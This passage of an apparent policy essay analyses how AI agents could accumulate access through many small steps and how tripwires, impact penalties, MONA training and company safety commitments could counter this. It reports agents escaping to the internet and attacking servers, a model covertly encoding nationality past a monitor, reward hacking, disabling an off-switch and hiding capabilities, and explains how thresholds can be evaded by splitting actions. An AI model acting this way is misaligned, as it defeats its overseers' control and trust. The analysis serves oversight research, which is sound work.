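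A vague tripwire also encourages a patient opponent to test what it can get away with. After Russia's 2022 invasion, Western governments sent Ukraine rocket artillery, then modern tanks, then fighter jets, and later allowed strikes inside Russia with longer-range missiles. Russia had warned against many of these steps but did not respond to any of them with nuclear weapons. Its vague warnings may have delayed the West, but they did not stop it.

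*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) makes a formal argument for vagueness. In its model, a small power can refuse inspections so that a big power doesn't know whether it has weapons of mass destruction. This ambiguity is a substitute for the weapons, so the small power has less reason to acquire them. But it also hides information, which can lead to serious mistakes, as when Iraq was invaded in 2003 although it had no such weapons.

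This model concerns hidden strength rather than hidden limits, so it applies to oversight only by analogy. The nearest equivalent is a company that keeps its AI uncertain about how closely it is monitored. That uncertainty could deter misbehaviour even if the company used fewer monitors than the AI suspected. But the company would be bluffing, and an AI that worked out how little anyone checked would no longer have a reason to hold back.

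Keeping the limits themselves vague has a more immediate disadvantage, because honest agents need to know them. Even Mythos 5 usually stopped when it had just read a reminder of its scope. Crossing a clear limit is also stronger evidence of misalignment. Suppose a misaligned agent would cross either kind of limit in one task out of ten. If honest agents cross a clear limit in one task out of a thousand, the misaligned agent is a hundred times as likely to cross it. If confusion leads honest agents to cross a vague limit in one task out of twenty, the misaligned agent is only twice as likely to cross it.

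A misaligned AI can use a clear limit to work out how much it can take without a response. The company should therefore set each limit as if an AI will always use all of it. A limit of $100 per request is inadequate because an agent that makes enough requests can spend any amount. A limit of $5,000 a month on the agent's total spending is acceptable if the company could afford to lose that much each month.

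The company can safely keep its choice of which actions to check unpredictable. Suppose it reviews each spending request with a probability equal to the monthly amount divided by $2,000. A request for $60 a month then has a 3% chance of review, and one for $10 has a 0.5% chance. Splitting the $60 into six $10 requests doesn't help the agent, because the number of reviews stays the same on average. Financial auditors use a similar method, called monetary unit sampling, to choose which invoices to check.

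If each of the cloud agent's 600 spending requests were for $60, the engineers would do about 18 reviews in five months, and the chance that they would do none would be less than one in 80 million. The company could explain the whole scheme to the agent without weakening it, as long as the agent couldn't predict or influence the draw. But the reviewer would have to look at everything the agent had accumulated, because a single $60 request would look harmless.

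### Five places to put a tripwire

The company could base a tripwire for the cloud agent on single actions, how fast the agent gains resources, how much it holds, irreversible steps, or the first time it acquires a new kind of resource.

| Tripwire on | What it catches | What it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | One large request | Any number of small ones | Many, if the limit is low |
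| Rate of gain | A sudden rush | Steady growth below the limit | Busy periods, such as a move to new servers |
| Holdings | Slow growth in anything people can count | Trust, influence and uncounted assets | Few, but regular if the business is growing |
| Irreversible steps | Deletions, data sent outside, software releases | Reversible steps that people come to depend on | Depends on how much of the job is irreversible |
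| First entry | A move into payroll, logins or the open internet | Growth within a kind it already has | At most one for each kind |

Lowering the limit on single actions achieves little. If the company halved it to $50, the agent would need 720 requests instead of 600 to add the same $36,000 a month, and the engineers would have to review every legitimate request for between $50 and $100.

A rate limit would stop an agent that tried to collect 400 systems in a weekend. But the cloud agent gains only 20 a week, so a limit of 25 a week would never stop it. Even an agent that reached this limit every week could gain 500 systems in 20 weeks. Rate limits mostly delay an agent, which helps only if another safeguard checks the total in the meantime.

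Tripwires against small steps naturally belong on an AI's total holdings, because a threshold on the total triggers a review however small each step is. If the company kept its review at 100 systems and added others at 200 and 400, the cloud agent would trigger the new ones after about 38 and 88 working days. More frequent reviews would find a problem sooner, but the reviewer would have less to examine each time.

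A hard cap is stronger than a review because the agent can't exceed it unless someone decides to raise it. But the people who make that decision could weaken the cap through a series of small increases. Ten increases of 10% each would multiply it by 2.6, and each one might seem reasonable. Whoever approves an increase should therefore see the original cap and every change since, not just the latest proposal.

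Tripwires on irreversible steps protect the company's ability to use rollback, but a reversible step can become irreversible later. Access to an archive is easy to withdraw when it is first granted, so a list of irreversible actions would not include it, but withdrawing it becomes hard once many nightly jobs rely on it. To catch such cases, the company could record which systems depend on each permission and treat a permission as irreversible once too many do.

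An agent's first entry into a new kind of resource comes closest to Schelling's difference between none and some. A tripwire there also limits false alarms. If the company sorts its resources into 12 kinds, an agent can trigger the tripwire at most 12 times, however many requests it makes. At OpenAI, the agents reached the internet more than six weeks before they took control of Hugging Face's servers. A tripwire on first entry could have drawn attention to that access immediately, when there was far less to undo. But the tripwire works only if someone has thought of the right kinds. A package server that can also carry messages might be listed only as a source of software.

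The last three tripwires cover much of what the others miss. With up to 12 first entries, three reviews of holdings and one irreversible step a week, the engineers would face at most 35 decisions in five months, compared with a thousand if they had to approve each request. They could spend an hour on each decision.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks and EU law

The companies that build the most advanced models have set red lines for themselves in published safety frameworks. Each framework lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to give substantial help with biological weapons, and the precautions that a model with those capabilities requires. Because models improve a little at a time, the choice of what triggers a new evaluation matters a lot.

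The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. Because the policy compared each model with the last one assessed, small updates added up. If each update multiplies effective compute by 1.5, four updates multiply it by about 5.1, which is enough to trigger an assessment. A rule that compared each model only with its immediate predecessor would never be triggered by these updates. In February 2026 Anthropic moved to a version built around risk reports every three to six months, regardless of how large the latest change seems.

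OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relied more on judgment. It covered new systems that substantially advanced the frontier of capability, and smaller updates if they brought an unexpectedly significant increase. These terms are imprecise, and a company has to partly evaluate an update before it knows whether the increase is significant. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The September 2025 version uses early warnings, set low enough that a model should trigger one before it reaches the dangerous level. This leaves a margin for improvements between evaluations, but someone has to estimate how large that margin should be.

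Gradual progress makes tripwires hard to place. *Smokey, this is not Nam, or already over the red line*, a forum post about Anthropic's evaluations, points out the very large gap between doing extremely well on a benchmark and being dangerous enough for a useful red line. A company's models can therefore pass every test it has without reaching a point where stopping seems clearly justified.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The threshold is precise but arbitrary, because nothing in particular changes in a model when its training passes 10²⁵ calculations. This matters less than it would in a confrontation between states,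 since the duty to notify applies automatically and no official has to decide whether a model slightly over the threshold is worth a dispute.

A bigger problem is that the Act's compute threshold can miss gains in capability that come after training, from better tools or more computing power for each task. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, based on factors such as their abilities and number of users, but an official then has to make that decision. Modifications leave another gap. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If regulators judged each modification alone, four companies in a row could each add 30% of the original compute, for a total of 120%, without any of them taking on those duties.

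Outsiders also have trouble verifying whether a model has crossed these thresholds. The developer counts its own computing power and runs most of the tests, and a model that suspects it is being tested may hide what it can do. Training compute is at least recorded, and an auditor could check the records against the developer's computing bills.

None of these thresholds applies to what a model has acquired since release, which is their most serious omission for small steps. DeepMind's framework comes nearest, with a level for models that could get around basic oversight well enough to threaten human control, but that is still a test of ability. The cloud agent could go from 50 systems to 450 without any change to the model behind it, so none of these rules would require a new evaluation. A framework could close part of this gap by limiting how many important systems a company's own agents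 can change without approval, and requiring a new assessment when the total reaches that limit.

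## Can an AI be trained so that small steps do not pay?

Tripwires and caps limit what an AI can take without changing its reasons for taking it, which developers could try to change through training. They train agents largely by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If accumulating access never improved the score, this training would give the agent no reason to accumulate it. To prevent such gains, developers could penalise the agent for the changes it makes, or stop rewarding early steps for what they make possible later.

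### Charging for change

An impact penalty lowers an agent's score according to how much it changes its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the score for each step as

**reward − β × d**

where d measures how far the world is from a reference point, called the baseline, and β sets the price. The agent should still make changes that are worth making. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward covers the charge. An agent that crosses a room can walk around a vase, and the second it would save by walking through the vase doesn't cover the charge for breaking it.

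Whether such a penalty discourages small steps depends on how the charge grows with the size of a change.

| How the charge works | One change of 10 | Ten changes of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Square of each change | 100 | 10 |
| Proportional to each change | 10 | 10 |
| Proportional, with the first unit of each step free | 9 | 0 |
| Square of the running total, charged as it grows | 100 | 100 |

If the penalty is the square of each change, an agent can reduce its total penalty by 90% by splitting one change into ten equal steps. Exempting small changes is even worse, because the agent can avoid the penalty entirely by keeping each step under the limit. This repeats the cloud company's mistake of approving every request under $100, though the exemption is tempting because it stops the penalty from interfering with trivial actions.

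Splitting an action into small steps doesn't reduce the total penalty if each step is penalized by how much it raises a score based on the running total. If the score is the square of the running total, the first unit adds 1² − 0² = 1, the second adds 2² − 1² = 3, and the tenth adds 19. The ten penalties sum to 100, the same as for taking all ten units at once, because the sum depends only on the starting and ending totals.

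Squaring the total also makes the penalty for each extra system larger than the last, so the 400th system adds 799 times as much as the first. Under a proportional penalty, each system adds the same amount, so if one is worth the penalty to the agent, 400 equally useful ones are too. The total has to include the systems of every copy of the agent, though. If the developer penalized each copy separately, a hundred copies with four systems each would receive a combined penalty of 1,600, while one agent with all 400 would receive 160,000.

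### What counts as no change?

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid world with a sushi dish on a conveyor belt and a hungry person at the end. The agent could reach its goal without touching the sushi, but it took the dish off the belt because the person eating it would have changed the world from that baseline. An office agent with this baseline might try to stop its colleagues from opening new accounts.

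An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But in another grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. After collecting the reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

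*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a stepwise baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back. A later version of Krakovna and colleagues' paper adopted a variant that avoided both kinds of bad behaviour.

The baselines treat gradual change differently. With a starting-state or inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty for the whole gap at every step until the gap closes. Suppose the cloud agent gains ten systems, one per step, and the penalty is 1 per system. Its penalties total 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 during those steps, and it receives another 10 at every later step until it gives the systems back. With a stepwise baseline, its penalties total 10, and the ten systems then count as normal. If the developer also squares each change or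 adds an allowance, the penalty for slow accumulation becomes small or zero.

Krakovna later described a related drawback in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), a forum post written under the name Vika. In the post's example, an agent has to open a door to go to the store. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes an open door, so the agent has no reason to close it. An agent that needed access to payroll for one job would likewise have no reason to give it up afterwards.

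The discussion of the post suggests going back to the inaction baseline but rewarding the agent only while its task stays done. An agent that put the vase back would then lose its reward. This approach seems well suited to permissions, because a company can easily penalize an agent for each extra permission for as long as the agent keeps it.

### Charging for power

The choice of what to measure matters as much as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' main measure, relative reachability, counts the situations an agent could have reached before but no longer can. It penalizes an agent for breaking a vase, but an AI that gains access usually loses no options, so it would receive no penalty.

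Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, charges for gains as well. The developer picks a set of extra goals, which can be random, and estimates how well the agent could achieve each one. The penalty for an action is

**Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|**

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could do on goal i after that choice. Administrator rights would help with almost any goal, so an agent would pay for them many times over. The charge is proportional, so an agent can't lower it simply by dividing a gain into parts. It also applies to losses, however, so an agent would pay to take access and pay again to return it.

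In one test, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling an off-switch. A version penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while the full version left it alone. The full version needed to look ahead to do this. Suppose one extra goal is to stay switched on, which is worth 250 in total at the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does so in the first step, comparing that with waiting one step gives a penalty of only 1, because the agent could still disable the switch in the second. Turner and colleagues fixed this by predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing for several more steps. If the prediction doesn't reach far enough, the penalty for a small step that prepares for a larger gain can be far too low.

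These experiments took place in tiny worlds where a program could work out the consequences of each action, which isn't possible in an office. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to agents built on language models. It replaces the estimates of Q with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and applies the penalty while the agent works instead of during training. It also adjusts the penalty's weight automatically. If the target is bad outcomes in 1% of actions, each bad outcome raises the weight by 99 units and each good one lowers it by 1. On a modified set of programming tasks, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the target rate.

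That is useful progress, but the guarantee covers the average rate of bad outcomes, not their total, which can keep growing for as long as the agent works. It also depends on someone recording each bad outcome, and a small step that everyone considers harmless lowers the penalty for the next one.

### Rewarding one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the steps that led to it, including ones that earned nothing at the time. An agent can therefore learn to collect access early because it will be useful later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues remove this link in *MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper whose title stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step's score is its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be. What happens later does not change the score.

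Suppose that requesting an unnecessary permission loses an agent 1 point now but earns it 10 points ten steps later. With a discount of 1% per step, the request is worth −1 + 0.99¹⁰ × 10, or about 8 points, under ordinary training, so the agent learns to make it. Under MONA, the request is worth −1 plus whatever the overseer awards. If the overseer sees no use for the permission and awards nothing, the agent learns not to ask, even if the overseer never suspects a plan.

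Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which bad code could pass. Its training score was high, but its code did poorly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower training score but wrote better code.

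In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then approved or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio as very low, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little disposable income. The monitor almost never penalised these summaries. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

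The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in data the researchers released, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did.

The loan experiment is the closest to salami tactics, because each summary looked acceptable and the harm came only from how the next step used it. But the loan and programming experiments each had only two steps, and Camera Dropbox is a toy environment. None of them shows that MONA would work over the cloud agent's thousand requests.

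### Who gives the approval?

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging a plan by whether it makes sense, not by how it turns out. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval score. The model again made hidden use of nationality, because a summary that secretly helped the copy earned more approval. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed the hidden signal and bet on a high score without reporting it.

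Having humans judge every step would be slow, so a practical system would probably need a trained model to approve steps. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. The best version never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with perfect approval. This is weak evidence either way, because an agent that can barely do the task has little chance to cheat at it. Heath also trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps instead of about a million, and mostly ran each version once.

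An overseer can also mistakenly reward a bad step, such as one of the cloud agent's requests for backup storage. MONA removes the reward for steps that seem pointless to the overseer, but it can still reinforce accumulating resources when each step seems reasonable on its own. The overseer should therefore see everything the agent already holds before judging each request.

MONA doesn't prevent misbehaviour within a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate and well below the size at which it could do unacceptable damage.

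### Limiting how unusual a plan can be

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of restraint in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those human traders take. It ranks them by how well they are expected to work and picks one at random from, for example, the best tenth.

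The AI picks each action in the best tenth ten times as often as the human traders did, and never picks the others. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times theirs. If human actions cause $1 of harm on average, the AI's actions cause at most $10 on average.

Over a thousand actions, that limit grows to $10,000, even if earlier actions don't make later ones riskier. If they do, the problem is much worse. A harmful plan might have ten steps, each of which people take one time in ten. People choosing each step independently would complete the plan by accident once in ten billion attempts. But if each step makes up the best tenth of the available options, a quantilizer that chooses step by step will complete the plan every time.

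A quantilizer that chose among whole plans would raise the probability of this plan at most tenfold, to one in a billion. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole run. Such a quantilizer is harder to build because it needs a realistic range of complete plans to choose from. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that it is difficult to choose the right range of behaviour and decide how selective the quantilizer should be.

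### Other sources of goals, and the pressure to perform

An AI may have goals that this training didn't give it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if a developer gives a model a lasting character, it may pursue plans that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. A model that already wanted more access might also accept the penalties in training, behave well, and wait. These methods are most useful against accumulation that training itself would teach.

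Methods like MONA also make an AI less capable by the usual measures. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Penalties have a similar drawback. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty until the agent becomes effective, but a company under pressure from competitors may keep lowering it past that point. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) note in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that practical defences usually keep an agent close to behaviour known to be safe, which can also block real improvements.

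In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still catch most cheating. The break-ins of 2026 weaken that argument. A company could use MONA selectively, though. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that its benefits may outweigh its drawbacks sooner in special cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. For an office agent, those would include work on permissions, payments and the logs its monitors read.

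## What would make overseers act on a small warning?

Training might leave an AI with little to gain from small steps, but no company can be sure its training has done this, so someone still has to respond when an alarm goes off. Better alarms won't help if engineers let every small gain pass, as the engineer with the archive did.

### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a person with the same problem. The person wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week they can receive $10,000 for moving up one setting, but they can never move back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each step seems to earn money without adding pain. At the top setting, the person has $10 million but is in such agony that they would give it all back to return to 0.

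Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), a short retelling, quotes Quinn's remark that "Most of us are like him in one way or another." Overseers can be like him too, because each approval gets them a little more finished work, and a company can't notice the difference between an agent with access to 230 systems and one with access to 231.

Quinn proposes choosing an acceptable stopping point in advance and keeping to it. Suppose the person chooses setting 50, which pays $500,000. The objection is that when they reach 50, they will still prefer 51 and can have it. On the usual theory of rational choice, nobody should turn down an option they prefer all things considered, so stopping at 50 is a mistake by the person's own standards.

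One reply is that the person knew about this temptation when they chose 50 and has learned nothing since. If the appeal of one more step justified going to 51, it would also justify going to 1,000. White (2017) defends a related method, "hypothetical-plan" reasoning. Critics might object that such a rule is invented to rescue this one case, and White responds by setting out the general conditions in which people should reason this way.

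The blog Philosophy Etc (2011) questions whether the steps are harmless. If every setting felt exactly like the next, setting 0 would feel exactly like setting 1,000. Some steps must therefore make the pain worse, even if the person can't tell by comparing neighbouring settings. If going from 0 to 1,000 does more than $10 million of harm, the average step does more than $10,000 of harm and isn't worth taking. This arithmetic assumes that pain and money can be measured on one scale, which a defender of the puzzle could deny.

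A company that takes Quinn's advice should record why it chose a limit along with the limit. Engineers could then approve access to the 101st system if the agent had been given a new job, but not merely because one more system seems harmless. Unlike the self-torturer, the company can also often undo earlier steps by taking access back.

### Making a response worth the trouble

In Maass's model, the engineer leaves a gain in place when r > v(i + x). Here r is the burden of responding, v is the chance that a response reverses the gain, i is the immediate loss, and x is the further loss the engineer expects. *Salami Tactics* proposes five countermeasures for states, and each has a counterpart for AI.

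As before, a slice works if it is larger than c − g (the taker's cost minus the later gains it hopes for) and smaller than r/v − x. The table starts from the archive example, with r = 10, v = 0.8 and x = 5, and adds c = 1 and g = 4. With those numbers, any slice smaller than 7.5 works.

| Maass's advice to states | Counterpart for an AI agent | Change | Slices that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have cheaper and more varied responses | Suspend one permission for a day | r falls from 10 to 6 | Up to 2.5 |
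| Prevent irreversible gains | Practise rollback, and delay new access | v rises from 0.8 to 1 | Up to 5 |
| Raise the cost of each step | Charge every request to a fixed budget | c rises from 1 to 6 | 2 to 7.5 |
| Watch for repetition | Show reviewers the whole series | x rises from 5 to 9 | Up to 3.5 |
| Send clear, consistent signals | Announce a hard cap and enforce it | g falls from 4 to 0 | 1 to 7.5 |

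Easier responses, rollback and attention to patterns change r, v and x directly. Clear signals and greater difficulty in taking each slice affect the taker by making very small slices pointless, so the taker needs a larger i, which is more likely to provoke a response.

No single change in the table is enough, but three together are. If r = 6, v = 1 and c = 6, the engineer tolerates only slices smaller than 1, while the agent gains only from slices larger than 2.

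Some of these measures already exist. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a system at OpenAI that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That leaves an AI less time to consolidate a gain, but stopping a whole workload over one odd permission is still a heavy response. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the company's Astra model, describes a lighter one. When a monitor suspects unauthorised behaviour, it can pause the task and ask the user to review the action. However, users tend to approve whatever they are asked to review.

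Maass also advises holding states responsible for third parties they sponsor. A company could likewise count anything an agent gains through helper agents or borrowed logins as the agent's own.

The article acknowledges that salami tactics pose a dilemma because they target things the defender doesn't care about enough to protect. A company probably has an emergency plan for its payroll but not for an old archive. Nobody would build the one-day suspension for the archive alone, so it makes sense to build it into the permission system once, for everything.

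### When everyone expects someone else to check

Easy responses don't help if nobody thinks responding is their job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in teams of AI agents. In the main experiment, agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model.

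The teams' software usually missed more sepsis patients than a single agent's software did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models.

Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix the harm once they noticed it. On average across the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for a single agent than for a team. Adjusting for those three behaviours shrank the difference to 4 points. This fits diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others, though a statistical adjustment can't prove the cause.

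Teams scored 26 points higher on average when one of the coders was named safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible did not reliably close the gap, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

The evidence is weaker on a second task, a news recommender, where the gaps were 3 to 17 points and diffusion of responsibility clearly explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were Claude models, and none of the agents faced a long series of minor warnings. Still, the result applies fairly directly to current practice, because AI agents already do much of the first review at leading companies. The company in the cloud example could make one person responsible for the agent's total access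 and let that person suspend any of it without asking permission.

### Tired reviewers and familiar warnings

That person could still become less careful over time, as Anthropic's paid testers did within one session. False alarms make this worse. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a real problem, and a monitor catches 90% of real problems but also flags 2% of harmless actions. For every real alarm there are about 22 false ones, so a reviewer who dismisses every alarm is right 96% of the time. If the monitor flagged only 0.2% of harmless actions, nearly a third of its alarms would be real.

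Another remedy is to pause an activity by default when the reviewer is unsure about it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for its most serious alerts. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop to those who want to continue. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. The rule applies only to likely violations of a critical security boundary, so the cloud agent's storage requests would never trigger it. Overseers could apply the same default to smaller gains by making access expire unless someone renews it.

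Reviewers can also get used to a warning that once worried them. The best-known study of this is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger. Srinivasan and colleagues cite the case as an example of a well-intentioned group that failed. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed on a cold-weather launch, and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of risk the normalization of deviance, and found that it happened mostly without anyone breaking the rules.

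Each safe flight was some evidence that the seals would hold, but not much. Challenger's last launch was the 25th shuttle mission. After 24 flights without a disaster, the chance of one on the next could still have been as high as about 12%. An agent's clean record after a few dozen unexplained permissions is similarly weak evidence.

### Commitments made in advance

AI companies have tried something close to Quinn's answer. In 2024, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI policy, argued for "if-then commitments": if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Anthropic had already adopted such a policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

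The policy did lead to action. In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 and that it has taken precautions when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold.

Anthropic replaced its pause commitment in February 2026 partly because it couldn't tell whether its models had reached the point at which it had resolved to stop. The models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish.

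Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as further reasons. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, says that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, and grades its own progress. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished one goal, an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, in October 2026, almost three months early. Public goals can push a company to work faster on safety, but the company doesn't have to stop anything if it misses one.

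A policy can also change in small steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from that year. Some revisions may well have been improvements, but a reader who compares each version only with the one before it could miss a large overall change.

OpenAI kept a similar commitment in August 2026. Early tests suggested that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities, and OpenAI said it couldn't rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI acted before it had proof, and by September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the "critical" threshold.

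### One large finding or many small ones?

A single alarming event or model prompted several of the clearest responses. In June 2026, because of security concerns, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest training run until August 28.

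A smaller warning came days before the attack, when the agents' traffic crashed the package server. A crashed server is an ordinary fault, and the staff who fixed it had no obvious reason to suspect anything more.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September looks more like a response to many small findings than to a single disaster. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The Hugging Face attack may still have mattered, because it had made people more alert to such behaviour. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were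 due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over safety.

In November, Anthropic judged that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing which says this judgement was based on Anthropic's overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models." A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold by itself, so someone who assessed only one model at a time would have found nothing to act on.

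Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with the pace of development. This is the clearest case of a company acting on a trend. But companies choose which decisions to announce, and none of these cases involved an agent that had merely accumulated ordinary, permitted access.

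### Acting alone or together

Competition makes all of these responses harder. In the archive example, a response would prevent a loss of 4.8. Suppose a company could prevent the same loss by pausing. If it would lose 10 by pausing alone, because rivals would take its customers, it should carry on. If every company paused and each lost only 4, it should pause too.

A developer that pauses alone may also achieve less, which lowers v. Anthropic argues in its revised policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards moved ahead. This concern is reasonable, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

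*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, and notes that agreement may be difficult. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation instead. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants the law to require risk assessments and to set speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

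OpenAI has since proposed that developers show their safeguards work before taking AI past a series of agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal doesn't yet set the first limit or the criteria for passing the check.
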